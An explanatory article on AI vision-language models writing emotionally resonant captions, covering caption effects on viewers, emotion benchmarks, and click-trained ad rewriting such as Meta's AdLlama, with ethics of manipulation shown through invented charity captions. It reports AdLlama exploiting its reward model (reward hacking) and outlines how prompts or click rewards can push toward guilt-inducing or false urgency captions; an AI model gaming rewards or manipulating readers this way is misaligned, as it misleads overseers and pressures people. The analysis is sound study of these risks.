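# Emotional captions written by AI and the ethics of persuasion and manipulation

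## What is an emotionally resonant caption?

A caption is the short text that someone publishes with a picture to describe it, frame it or ask something of the reader. The most familiar example is the line under a newspaper photograph, but advertising copy, charity appeals and social media posts are also captions when they accompany a picture. An emotionally resonant caption is written to make the reader feel something about the picture, often so that they will click, share, buy or donate.

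Vision-language models, AI models that take in pictures and text together and produce text, can now write such captions too. A user can give one a photograph and ask for a caption that is sad, urgent or funny, or ask for several and pick one. *RONA* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee, 2025) tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by asking for five captions per picture, each with a different link between words and image. For instance, one caption restated the scene, while another extended it with new ideas or a story. On pictures from Twitter and the New York Times, the resulting captions were mostly more varied, and mostly closer to what people had written, than those produced by a plain request for diversity.

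Captions for the same picture can differ a great deal in what they do to a reader. Take an invented example. A relief charity posts a photograph of a woman in the doorway of a flooded house. She is safe with a neighbour, and donations buy bedding and pumps. The charity has four captions:

- Caption A: "A woman stands in the doorway of a flooded house."
- Caption B: "The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding." This is true.
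- Caption C: "She will not survive another night without you." This is false.
- Caption D: "Would you leave her there?" The charity chose this one because it drew the most clicks.

### How words steer a picture that stays the same

In *Rhetoric of the Image*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) used the term "anchorage" for the way a caption narrows a picture's many possible meanings, some of which a viewer might otherwise take up and others ignore. At the simplest level, the caption identifies what the picture shows. Barthes describes an advertisement with a plateful of something hard to make out, which the caption identifies as rice and tuna with mushrooms. At a second level, the caption guides how viewers interpret what they see. An advertisement for preserves showed a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which might have suggested a poor harvest. The caption, "as if from your own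 garden", steered readers instead towards the pleasant idea of home-grown fruit.

Caption A does only the first job. Someone looking at the flooded doorway might still wonder how deep the water is, whether the house can be saved, or why the woman has not left. Caption B directs the reader to the beds, which the photograph may not show, and then to a purchase that would replace them. Caption D makes the picture about abandonment and casts the reader as the person who might abandon the woman.

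This kind of steering works partly by leaving things out. *Robust Image Emotion Classification via Multi-Level Affective Captioning* (2025) compares two machine-written captions of the same concert picture. The plain caption listed the musicians, "a saxophonist, a guitarist, and a drummer". The caption written with emotional guidance dropped the list and kept the singer's high kick and the lively mood.

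Barthes interpreted advertisements but took no measurements. Experiments give his idea mixed support, and the evidence is weakest on whether words change where people look. Davies, Reani and colleagues (2017), in *Does descriptive text change how people look at art?*, tracked the eyes of 42 people as they viewed eight paintings for ten seconds each. Some read an expert's description before each painting and the others read nothing. The groups' eye movements differed for only one painting, an abstract work, although those who had read the descriptions believed that the text had changed how they looked. The catalogue descriptions noted details such as a pale coat with a white collar, so they resemble caption A far more than caption D. *Titles and Semantic Violations Affect Eye Movements When Viewing Contemporary Paintings* cites other work in which labels did direct the gaze to important parts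 of an image. Perhaps words guide the eye mainly when it is unclear what matters in a picture. The woman in the flooded doorway is clearly the focus of her picture, so her caption probably affects how readers interpret her more than where they look.

The evidence on feelings is better. In *Description-based reappraisal regulate the emotion induced by erotic and neutral images* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2013), 40 participants saw pictures of household objects and of erotic couples, each after a neutral or a positive description. For example, a picture of a desktop computer might follow a sentence about who owned it or one about how it had brought two people together and let them fall in love. Participants rated pictures higher after the positive descriptions, on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). For household objects, women's average rating rose from 5.50 to 6.26 while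 men's barely changed, though the analysis found no reliable difference between the sexes.

Those ratings came seconds after a cheerful sentence and may partly echo it. The brain recordings in the same experiment were less consistent. A response that usually grows with emotional intensity rose for the household objects after a positive description but fell for the erotic pictures. Still, other results agree with the ratings. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Foti and Hajcak, in which people found unpleasant pictures less stirring when the description was neutral rather than negative. In *Effectiveness of labels in digital art experience*, people reported more positive and fewer negative emotions towards paintings after reading a descriptive label than they had before, while a comparison group did not change.

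In a pilot study reported in *Video, text, and memory* (Demaree, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 297 people watched a two-minute video of a tense scene in a rideshare car or at a council meeting. They also read an account of what supposedly happened afterwards, in which the people in the video either came to an understanding (the mild version) or a murder followed (the dark version). The dark text made viewers feel worse, but the difference between the texts explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in how their mood changed. This may understate the effect on the general public, because the university's ethics board required the researchers to exclude volunteers who react strongly to hearing about violence.

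In the main study, which had 649 participants, emotional text also left people with a poorer memory of what the video had shown. Caption C works much like the murder story, because it adds an event outside the frame that can't be checked against the picture. Someone who reads it may feel more about the photograph and remember less of it.

### Depicted, expressed and evoked emotion

A caption can be "emotional" because of what a person in the picture seems to feel (depicted emotion), what the wording conveys (expressed emotion), or what the reader comes to feel (evoked emotion). These emotions can differ. The woman in the doorway might look tired, or even relieved. Caption A conveys almost no emotion, while caption C conveys desperation and caption D reproach. A reader of caption D might feel pity or guilt, or might resent the question.

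A viewer's emotion often overlaps with that of the person in the picture, because people empathise (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *EEmo-Bench*, presents a test of how well AI models judge the feelings that pictures evoke. It calls the subject's emotion "expressed", which is "depicted" in the terms above. Older picture collections often mixed the viewer's and the subject's emotions in their labels, so Gao and colleagues had 15 people look at 1,960 photographs and rank up to three emotions that each one evoked in them. Researchers make a similar distinction for text. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) cites EmoBank, a collection of 10,000 English sentences with separate ratings for the emotion the writer expressed and the emotion a reader felt.

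Readers do not reliably recognise even the emotions a writer means to express. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts with pictures from the people who had written them, and asked them which emotions they had expressed. Other readers then tried to identify those emotions in 1,440 of the posts. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, individual readers averaged 0.47. They did best with sadness (0.60) and worst with surprise (0.35).

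In the same study, a model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on the text alone scored 0.50 at recognising the author's emotion, and one that had only the pictures scored 0.30. Text and picture together reached 0.51, and the score was still 0.50 when the researchers swapped in random pictures. These results come from personal posts and don't show how strongly anyone felt, but they suggest that whoever writes the caption controls most of the emotion that others can recognise in a post. Bagdon and colleagues describe that emotion as starting with an event in the author's life. A caption from a vision-language model has no such event behind it, and the emotion it expresses comes only from its wording.

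Evoked emotion is harder to determine because viewers differ. In *Impressions*, Kruk, Ziems and Yang (2023) asked people what each of 1,440 photographs made them think, feel or believe. The emotional tone of the answers varied from person to person about ten times as much as the tone of literal captions does, but the variation was still small in absolute terms. A caption writer can therefore make a fair guess at how most people will react to a picture, and write for that reaction.

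Researchers often describe a feeling with two scales instead of a name. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) follows the psychologist James Russell in using valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Arousal can separate feelings that share a name. Gao and colleagues give the example of joy, which is close to excitement at high arousal and to relaxation at low arousal. Arousal also separates gloom from panic, since both are unpleasant but panic is much higher in arousal.

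The flood photograph would be unpleasant even without a caption. *Affective integration in climate change communication* reports earlier findings that pictures of floods produce negative feelings, and that the climate pictures people judged most relevant to climate change were also more unpleasant and more arousing. Caption A probably does little to change how the picture makes the reader feel. Caption C pushes the reader strongly towards high arousal. Caption B may well be as sad as C, but it connects the sadness to a fact and a price.

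### Where these captions appear

Advertisers have used emotionally resonant captions the longest, and the flood example illustrates their use in fundraising. Health campaigns pair pictures with words to make a danger such as smoking feel real. On social media, ordinary users write captions to share a feeling with friends, while companies, charities and political groups write them for strangers.

Picture descriptions for blind and low-vision readers are a different case because they replace the picture instead of accompanying it. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reviews studies in which preferences depended on the platform and the reader's goal. Hair colour, for example, mattered on dating websites. Subjective details were rarely among the things readers wanted. This favours starting with something like caption A and adding detail where the setting calls for it.

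Errors and exaggerations also do more harm to blind readers. *CANVAS* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users placed too much trust in captions that sounded certain. A sighted reader can compare caption C with the photograph and see a woman standing in a doorway, but a blind reader who gets only the caption has nothing to check it against.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

All these uses involve influence, and some kinds are more acceptable than others. Rational persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Coercion applies so much pressure, usually through a threat, that nobody could reasonably expect the person to refuse. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually consider suspect. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists everyday examples, such as making someone feel guilty for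 preferring a different option and stirring up an emotion that makes an action seem more appropriate than it is.

None of the flood captions is coercive, since a reader can scroll past without penalty. Caption B comes closest to rational persuasion. It is sad, but a reader can ask whether the beds were really lost and whether £10 is a fair price for bedding, and can decide to give the money elsewhere. Caption C is deceptive because it makes readers fear for the woman's life when her life is not in danger.

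Emotion alone does not make a caption manipulative, or caption B would count as manipulative along with caption C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the harm from smoking, which do not seem obviously manipulative even when the viewer learns nothing new from them. Making someone feel guilty may also be fair if what they prefer to do is seriously wrong.

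Caption D is the hardest to classify because philosophers dispute where manipulation begins. Some locate it in bypassing a person's reason, others in trickery or pressure. A single question under a photograph exerts very little pressure, so by that measure alone caption D is close to ordinary persuasion. It also contains no false statement. But the woman is at a neighbour's house and nobody is leaving her anywhere, so any guilt the question produces is about something that is not happening. Someone who thinks of manipulation as tricking people into feelings that do not fit the facts would call caption D manipulative.

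## How does a system choose emotional words for a picture?

To write an emotional caption, a system needs a representation of the picture, a target emotion and a way to produce words that fit both. Older systems had a separate component for each. A modern vision-language model does most of this in one network, and the user usually specifies the emotion in the instruction.

### From photograph to sentence

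The system first encodes the picture, turning its pixels into lists of numbers that a language model can use. *Adaptive Emotional Video Captioning via Affective Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with descriptions. CLIP turns each video frame into 512 numbers. For the flood photograph, an encoder's numbers would reflect the water, the doorway and the woman, but nothing outside the frame, such as the neighbour who took her in, the children's beds or the price of bedding.

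The system then estimates what viewers are likely to feel, or the user names the feeling they want. *Affection* (Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a caption writer that works either way. One network estimates how likely viewers are to feel each of eight emotions or "something else", and the caption writer then receives an emotion along with the picture. For a picture of a Ferris wheel, it wrote that the wheel was exciting to see when given "excitement", and wrote about being afraid of heights when given "fear". For the flood photograph, the estimate might be 60 per cent sadness and 20 per cent fear, with the rest divided among the other categories. A charity that wants donations can ignore the estimate and choose urgency or guilt instead.

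The language model then writes the caption one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the picture, the emotion and the words so far, then picks a likely one. If the charity asks for a neutral description, the result will probably resemble caption A. If the charity asks for sadness and supplies the facts about the beds and the £10, the model can write caption B.

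A request for something frightening and urgent could produce caption C. Urgent appeals often say that someone will die without help, so the system is likely to use those words whether or not this woman is in danger. None of the steps checks the caption against her situation. A request for something that makes readers feel guilty could produce caption D, but the charity chose that caption separately, by counting clicks.

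### Early systems

Mathews, Xie and He (2015), in *SentiCap*, ran two word-predicting networks side by side. One had learned from more than 413,000 factual captions. The other started as a copy of it and then learned from a small set of captions with emotional wording. Mathews and colleagues trained a positive version on 2,873 such sentences and a negative version on 2,468. Before each word, a switch set how much weight each network received:

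P(word) = P(factual) × P(word | factual network) + P(sentiment) × P(word | sentiment network)

Suppose the caption so far is "A woman stands in the doorway of a". The factual network gives "flooded" a probability of 0.6 and "ruined" 0.02, while the sentiment network gives them 0.1 and 0.4 (these numbers are invented). If the switch puts 0.8 of the weight on sentiment, "ruined" gets 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.32, compared with 0.20 for "flooded". If sentiment gets only 0.1 of the weight, "flooded" gets 0.55 and "ruined" 0.06. This is how so few emotional sentences could be enough, since the system already had its grammar and most of its nouns from the factual captions and only had to learn where to put emotional words.

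Mathews and colleagues needed three attempts to get even those sentences. Crowd workers who were free to write what they liked produced long, imaginative rants, and those asked to insert emotional phrases into existing captions produced lines such as "a bear inside the beautiful water". In the third attempt, which worked, people rewrote a factual caption using at least one of ten suggested adjective-noun pairs, so SentiCap's captions express emotion mostly through adjectives.

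Judges compared each SentiCap caption with a factual one for the same picture. They rated the positive captions more positive 88 per cent of the time and the negative captions more negative 72.5 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the emotion the captions expressed, and nobody measured what readers felt. A crude method that attached a common positive adjective to a random noun scored 85 per cent for positive captions, only three points lower. It scored 61 per cent for negative captions, so the switching model helped more there.

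Other researchers looked for emotion in the people in the picture. Mohamad Nezami, Dras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Captioning using Facial Expression and Attention*, trained a network to recognise facial expressions and passed its output to a caption writer, using about 11,000 photographs that contained faces. The captions described a wider variety of actions and came closer to those that people had written, though the improvement didn't come from more emotional adjectives. For the flood photograph, a system like this might use the woman's expression to write that she "waits" or "stares" instead of "stands", which may convey her feelings better than calling her sad.

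*ArtEmis*, a 2021 project on artworks, and *Affection*, its successor for photographs, collected viewers' emotional reactions. For *Affection*, Achlioptas and colleagues showed each of 85,007 photographs to at least six people. Participants chose their main emotion and explained it by referring to something in the picture. One person was angry at a photograph of caged birds because they thought birds should be free. The 526,749 answers gave caption writers people's reasons for their feelings, which SentiCap lacked.

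A system trained on these answers learns to produce reasons too. For a picture of giraffes it wrote, "the giraffes are in a zoo enclosure and I feel sad for them". Achlioptas and colleagues showed new judges 500 photographs, each with one explanation by a person and one by the machine. With the best version of the system, judges thought both explanations were human 46 per cent of the time and only the machine's was human 19 per cent of the time. So by 2022 a fairly small system could imitate a sincere reaction to a picture.

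### Step-by-step prompts

Large vision-language models removed the need to train a special network for each style. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Emotional Generation Capability of Large Language Models via Emotional Chain-of-Thought*, wrote a prompt that takes a model through four steps before it writes a caption of up to 30 words:

1. Describe what the picture is about.
2. Think about the emotional reactions people will have when they see it.
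3. Think about how to use empathy or humour to make it appealing.
4. Think about how the proposed caption might affect people emotionally.

One test picture showed a child watching a skateboarder. A person had described it as a happy kid watching a man do tricks. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, predicted awe, nostalgia or joy at the second step and finally wrote, "Defying gravity against the city backdrop, where youthful awe meets bold dreams." The caption leaves out both the skateboarder and the child and keeps mostly the predicted feelings.

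Li and colleagues had another model, GPT-3.5, score the captions out of 40. On ordinary photographs, the four steps raised GPT-4V's average from 31.6 to 36.4. This is weak evidence that the captions got better, because GPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions of the pictures and its scoring criteria largely repeated the guideline in GPT-4V's prompt. Li and colleagues also asked three people with master's degrees in psychology to score a sample of 50 captions. These raters' averages ranged from 27.4 to 32.3, all below the 33.6 that GPT-3.5 gave. The gap between the strictest and most generous rater was about as large as the gain from the prompt.

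That guideline forbids captions that imply negative emotions towards anyone or anything, or that have a negative emotional effect on people. Captions C and D would clearly break it, and caption B might too, since it makes people sad. But a user can delete the guideline, which is only a few lines of text, and keep the four steps. In the second step, the system might then predict that viewers will pity the woman, and in the third it could look for words that turn pity into guilt. The same approach works without a picture, for example to make a written argument more emotional.

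Later prompts require more evidence from the picture. *AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines guidance about visual details with reasoning in stages, which raised models' scores for writing to a chosen emotion by about four percentage points. In *Robust Image Emotion Classification via Multi-Level Affective Captioning*, GPT-4o examines the scene, objects, facial expressions and actions, and then how these relate to each other. It does this three times for each picture, and the system keeps the most consistent sentence.

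A smaller language model reads these sentences, which are not for publication, along with short emotional labels for the picture, and names the emotion that the picture evokes. On a set of social media photographs with eight possible emotions, the whole system was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4o when asked directly. The comparison is uneven because the system had trained on labelled pictures from the same set and GPT-4o had not. When a picture contained writing, as between 16 and 25 per cent did in three of the collections, the system ignored the scene and judged the emotion from the writing alone.

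In video, feelings can also change or mix over time. The system by Wang and colleagues estimates how strongly a clip conveys each of 34 kinds of emotion and uses this to weight 179 emotion words. A language model then writes the caption from the video and these weights. Earlier systems ruled out every word under a kind of emotion that scored low, so one early mistake could exclude the right word. Wang and colleagues give every word at least a small weight, so the right word can still be chosen. On their main test, 82 per cent of the emotion words were correct, up from 76 per cent for the best earlier system. One earlier system had described a man happily eating a banana as sad.

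The measure counts a caption as correct only if it contains an emotion word, so caption A would score zero even if a plain description suited the clip best. A system tuned to do well on this measure will always name a feeling.

### How well models predict what viewers feel

All of these methods depend on guessing well what the viewer will feel. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how well models do this. It gave 16 models three collections of pictures that psychologists had already shown to people, with roughly 40 to 70 people rating each one. The models had to name the emotion that people had rated highest for each picture. The strongest models also had to rate how much of each emotion an average person would feel.

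Nowicki and colleagues report F1 for the naming task, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the pictures that evoke an emotion and rarely names that emotion for pictures that don't evoke it. They report correlation for the ratings, which reaches 1 when a model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with people's.

| Picture collection | Pictures | Emotions to choose from | Best F1 for naming the main emotion | Average correlation, Gemini 3 Flash | Correlation for arousal, Gemini 3 Flash |
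|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Affective Picture System | 692 | 6 | 68.5 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Nencki Affective Picture System | 504 | 6 | 84.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Library of AI-Generated Affective Images | 480 | 12 | 74.8 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best average correlation on all three collections. It was very good at judging disgust, sadness and whether a picture is pleasant or unpleasant. Arousal was much harder to judge, partly because people disagree about it too. When Nowicki and colleagues compared two halves of the group that had rated the AI-generated pictures, their arousal ratings correlated at only 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation was still much lower, at 0.39. Models also tended to overestimate how intensely people would react.

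On the two older collections, the average F1 for anger was only about 12. But anger was the main emotion for just 22 pictures in one collection and 7 in the other, so a few mistakes could lower the score sharply. When Gemini 3 Flash instead rated how much anger each picture would evoke, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 or better on every collection. The model seems to detect anger reasonably well but seldom rank it first.

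Models are improving, though unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4.1 on both older collections but did slightly worse on the AI-generated pictures. Nowicki and colleagues ran the newest models in their study in March 2026, so current models may well do better.

She and colleagues found the same weakness with different pictures. They tested 23 models on 8,086 pictures from nine collections. Of the models' mistakes in naming emotions, 72 per cent were about intensity, such as confusing amusement with contentment, and 28 per cent mixed up positive and negative. A model will probably be right that the flood photograph makes viewers feel bad, but it may be wrong about how bad. This matters for captions B and C, which differ mainly in arousal. The tests used pictures without captions, so a model that predicts reactions to the photograph alone well could still be wrong about how caption C affects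 a reader.

Models also rely heavily on faces. Researchers covered the faces in 500 photographs and kept only those where a person could still infer the emotion from the rest of the scene. The F1 score fell by 11.1 per cent. But a face shows the emotion depicted in a picture, which may differ from what viewers feel. If a woman in a photograph looks relieved, a model that relies on her face might predict relief in viewers who pity her.

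Models seem better at writing to a given emotion than at recognising one, but the scoring method inflates the difference. One open model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, scored 42 for recognising emotions, 65 for writing to a target emotion and 74 for explaining why a picture evokes a given emotion. She and colleagues calculated the writing and explanation scores by dividing ratings of 1 to 5 by five, so even the worst possible answer gets 20 per cent. The scale alone probably doesn't account for the 32-point gap between explaining and recognising. A model can evidently explain convincingly why a picture evokes an emotion that it would not have identified itself.

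### Why the words can be wrong

Choosing an emotion is difficult partly because there may be no single right one. Half of the photographs in *Affection* drew at least one positive and one negative reaction. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, since one dissenter in a group of six is enough, and a clear majority chose the same emotion for two-thirds of the photographs. People disagreed more about artworks, and only 46 per cent of the pictures in *ArtEmis* had such a majority.

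Tests of emotion prediction often leave out pictures whose emotion people disagree about. She et al. had annotators remove pictures with an ambiguous emotion, and affective captioning scored 82 per cent on an eight-emotion set that includes only pictures where at least three of five people agreed. A charity's own photographs have not been filtered this way, so models will probably do worse on them.

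Telling a model more about the viewer might help, but so far it has not helped much. Nowicki and colleagues told two models the age, gender, country and current mood of each person whose ratings they had to predict. The effects were small and inconsistent, and giving them age, gender and country without mood tended to make the predictions worse. The study was a pilot with a single picture collection, and it did not test what a company could do with years of a person's clicks and purchases.

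Emotional captions can also include details that the picture doesn't support. Mathews and colleagues print two captions that crowd workers wrote for the same photograph of a train. The positive one describes a painted train driving through a "lovely city", and the negative one describes an abandoned train sitting alone in the "gloomy countryside". The workers were only asked to change the feeling, but they also changed the place and the state of the train. Negative captions seem especially prone to this. When other workers rated how well the captions described their pictures on a four-point scale, the negative ones averaged 2.7, compared with 3.3 for the positive and 3.4 for the factual. A system trained on such captions learns these distortions as well as the emotional wording.

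Even an accurate description can get the feeling wrong, because the feeling may depend on a story that the picture does not contain. Mathews and colleagues point out that a photograph's owner and the owner's friends know things about it that a stranger does not, and that a change of context could turn a positive caption negative. For example, the flood photograph might come from a rescue team that is celebrating because everyone got out, and a system with only the pixels could not tell.

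Achlioptas and colleagues partly fixed the problem of captions that do not match their pictures. Their system writes several candidates and ranks them by a weighted sum of two scores: how likely the captioning model was to produce the sentence, and how well CLIP can identify the right picture from it. The ranking corrected some mistakes, such as replacing a caption about people waiting for a bus with one that correctly placed them in a crowded airport. But CLIP can only compare a sentence with what is visible. "She will not survive another night without you" does not conflict with a picture of a woman in a flooded doorway, so a check like this could accept caption C.

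Training data also make a system more likely to choose some emotions than others. In *Affection*, people chose a positive emotion in 71 per cent of their answers and a negative one in 21 per cent. Contentment was the clear majority choice for about 35 per cent of the photographs, and anger for 0.35 per cent. SentiCap's list of emotional phrases had 1,027 positive entries and 436 negative ones. Some of this imbalance reflects the world, since most photographs are not upsetting and a still picture seldom makes people angry. But a system trained on these data still learns that contentment is a much safer guess than anger.

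The skew could affect how the flood photograph is captioned. Some viewers might be angry that nobody had repaired the flood defences. A system trained on data like these would seldom suggest that reaction, and the guideline by Li and colleagues would rule it out if the anger were aimed at the people responsible. The charity would be more likely to get captions about sorrow or hope, which invite a donation, than captions about who was to blame for the flooded house.

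## How is caption writing tuned to change what people do?

A charity that asks a model for a sad caption is guessing that sadness will bring in donations. A company that records what its readers do doesn't have to guess or name an emotion. It can train the model on those records to write the kind of caption people have clicked on before.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta language model that rewrites advertising text. The advertiser enters a text, and the model suggests variations based on that text alone, without using the ad's picture. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions with the same picture.

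Meta's first model for this task, released in November 2023, learned by imitating ads that a larger language model had rewritten, following instructions such as "make clear", "empathize" or "pose as a question". A later version also learned from rewrites by contractors. A model trained this way learns the idea of a good ad reflected in its examples. AdLlama started from that later version and was then trained further on what Facebook users had actually done.

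### Pairs of ads with the same picture

Many Facebook advertisers were already testing several texts of their own for one ad, with the same picture, title and target audience. If one text had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views), the words were probably the reason. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's software chose among the versions while they ran and may have shown them to somewhat different people.

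Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and built about 7 million pairs from them. Each pair consists of two texts and a record of which one had the higher click-through rate. The pairs served to train a reward model, which gives any text a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of ranking things from head-to-head results, turns two scores into a probability:

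P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each text has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If text 1 scores 1.0 higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent, and a gap of 2.0 raises it to 88 per cent. The chance depends only on the gap, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the actual winner of each pair a high probability. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scored the winner 1.0 above the loser, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the winner 1.0 below the loser, the penalty is 1.31, and the model changes more.

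Suppose 10,000 people see each of two flood captions. Caption B ("The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding.") gets 300 clicks, and caption D ("Would you leave her there?") gets 340. The reward model learns that D beat B, and it would learn the same if D had received 900 clicks, because the pair records only the winner. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that learned from the click-through rates, but it was worse at ordering similar texts.

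The finished reward model picked the winner in only about 57 per cent of the pairs it had not trained on, when guessing at random would get 50. Some of the errors are probably due to luck in the data, which no model could predict. A text with a true click-through rate of 3 per cent gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views, give or take about eight, so two equally good texts can easily finish ten clicks apart.

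### Training the writer

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. AdLlama writes a new version of an ad, the reward model scores it, and the training software adjusts AdLlama accordingly. The software tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

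The advertiser's original text is x, the new version is y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far AdLlama's word choices have moved from those of the model it started as. The KL penalty limits this drift because the reward model scores ordinary ads more reliably than strange ones, so a model that drifts too far could produce strange texts that score well by mistake. The last term penalizes every word or piece of a word, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. The numbers β and α set the weight of each penalty.

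β matters a great deal. Suppose that the starting model was equally likely to write captions B and D, and that D scores 1.0 higher. Leaving length aside, the writer that does best on this formula will produce D more often than B by a factor of e^(1/β). If β is 1, that is 2.7 times as often. If β is 0.25, it is 55 times as often. (These values are invented.) The reward model may think that D has only a 73 per cent chance of beating B, and the trained writer can still produce D almost every time. The length penalty pushes the same way, since caption B needs ten words to mention the beds and the price and caption D needs only five.

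After a certain point in training, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its ads got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive text. It had probably begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a saved copy of AdLlama from a suitable point in the training. These checks catch text that no longer works as an ad, but a fluent sentence that makes people feel guilty would probably pass them.

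### The trial on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or the imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7 per cent higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent, or about two more clicks per thousand views. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.0296).

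The size of the effect is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. The trial counted all the ads an advertiser created to get a response, including any without AI text, so the effect on AI-written ads alone could be larger.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better sentences. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations, about 20 each compared with 17, but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Facebook favours the versions that do best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from. The trial also compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

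Meta trained its model on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers in the trial could be seeking purchases, sign-ups or donations, but the main result covers only clicks. Someone who clicks on a charity's ad and immediately closes the page counts as much as someone who clicks and then gives £100.

### What a click leaves out

One reader might see caption B, think £10 is a fair price for dry bedding and click. Another might see caption D, feel accused and click to make the feeling stop. The record would show one click for each. A third might feel just as guilty about caption D but scroll on, and the record would look the same as if that person had never noticed the ad. In the invented test above, caption D won by 40 clicks, and 9,660 people saw it without clicking. The reward model would learn only that D won, however bad the caption made those people feel.

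Training on clicks favours pressure only when pressure gets more clicks. If caption B had received 340 clicks and D 300, the same training would have favoured plain facts and prices. The problem is that a click reward doesn't distinguish between informing people and pressuring them, so the result depends on which works better on a given audience. Rewarding donations instead would exclude people who only click out of curiosity, but it could still favour pressure because people also give money out of guilt.

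An older system gives some idea of what wording tends to attract clicks. For *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2020), Youngmann, Yom-Tov and colleagues worked at Microsoft with about 114,000 text-only health ads from search results. For each search, such as one about a cough, they paired ads that had lower click-through rates with ads that had higher ones. They then trained a network to turn the first kind into the second, much as translation software turns French into English. A separate network wrote new ads from web pages.

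In a live test of 20 ads in 2020, the rewritten ads got 32 per cent more clicks than the human originals. The ads written from web pages got 28 per cent fewer, and those that went through both networks did about as well as the originals. The test was small, with only about 300 views for some ads, and the increase and the decrease both only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had also picked ads that their software predicted would beat the originals.

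To see what the rewriting network had changed, Youngmann and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 265 ads for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how stirring), then trained models on the ratings to score the rest. The rewritten ads scored higher on both, and 72 per cent of them contained a verb telling the reader to do something, such as "browse" or "check", compared with 65 per cent of the originals. Nobody had asked for these changes. In one human-written ad, the advertiser asked what dark urine means and invited people to read about the causes. The rewritten version presented it as a sign "to never ignore".

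Among the human ads, click-through rate correlated at 0.72 with arousal and at 0.62 with how far valence was from neutral. These correlations don't prove that stirring words cause clicks, since the ads came from different advertisers offering different things. The training pairs have the same problem, though Meta's are better because both texts in a pair advertise the same thing. Still, the network did raise arousal, and its ads got more clicks. If the pattern holds for charity appeals, training on clicks would tend to move captions away from caption A, the plain description of a woman in a doorway.

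### Predicting likes and fitting pictures to people

Adobe tried a method that needs no reward model. In *Large Content and Behavior Models*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) wrote people's reactions into the training text. For example, they followed a description of a video's scenes with a sentence giving the number of views and the percentage of viewers who had liked the video. The training data included more than 40,000 YouTube videos, as well as posts from a collection of 168 million tweets by company accounts.

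A model trained on such text can predict how many likes a post will get, and it can also write a post when given a description of the picture, the account, the date and a level of likes. A charity could describe the flood photograph, ask for a post with a high level of likes and use the result.

The model correctly predicted whether later tweets would get many or few likes 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. The tweets it wrote were also mostly closer to the real ones than GPT-3.5's were, but a tweet can resemble a popular one without being popular. Likes also depend heavily on who is posting. The model takes this into account, but it has no equivalent of Meta's pairs to separate the effect of the words.

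When choosing among 30 emotions for video advertisements, the trained model was right 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the language model Adobe started from. But the trained model was better at predicting whether a video's comments would be positive or negative (73 per cent compared with 66). A system can apparently get better at predicting an audience's reaction while getting worse at naming the emotions involved, which makes it harder to check the system by asking it which emotion a caption is meant to evoke.

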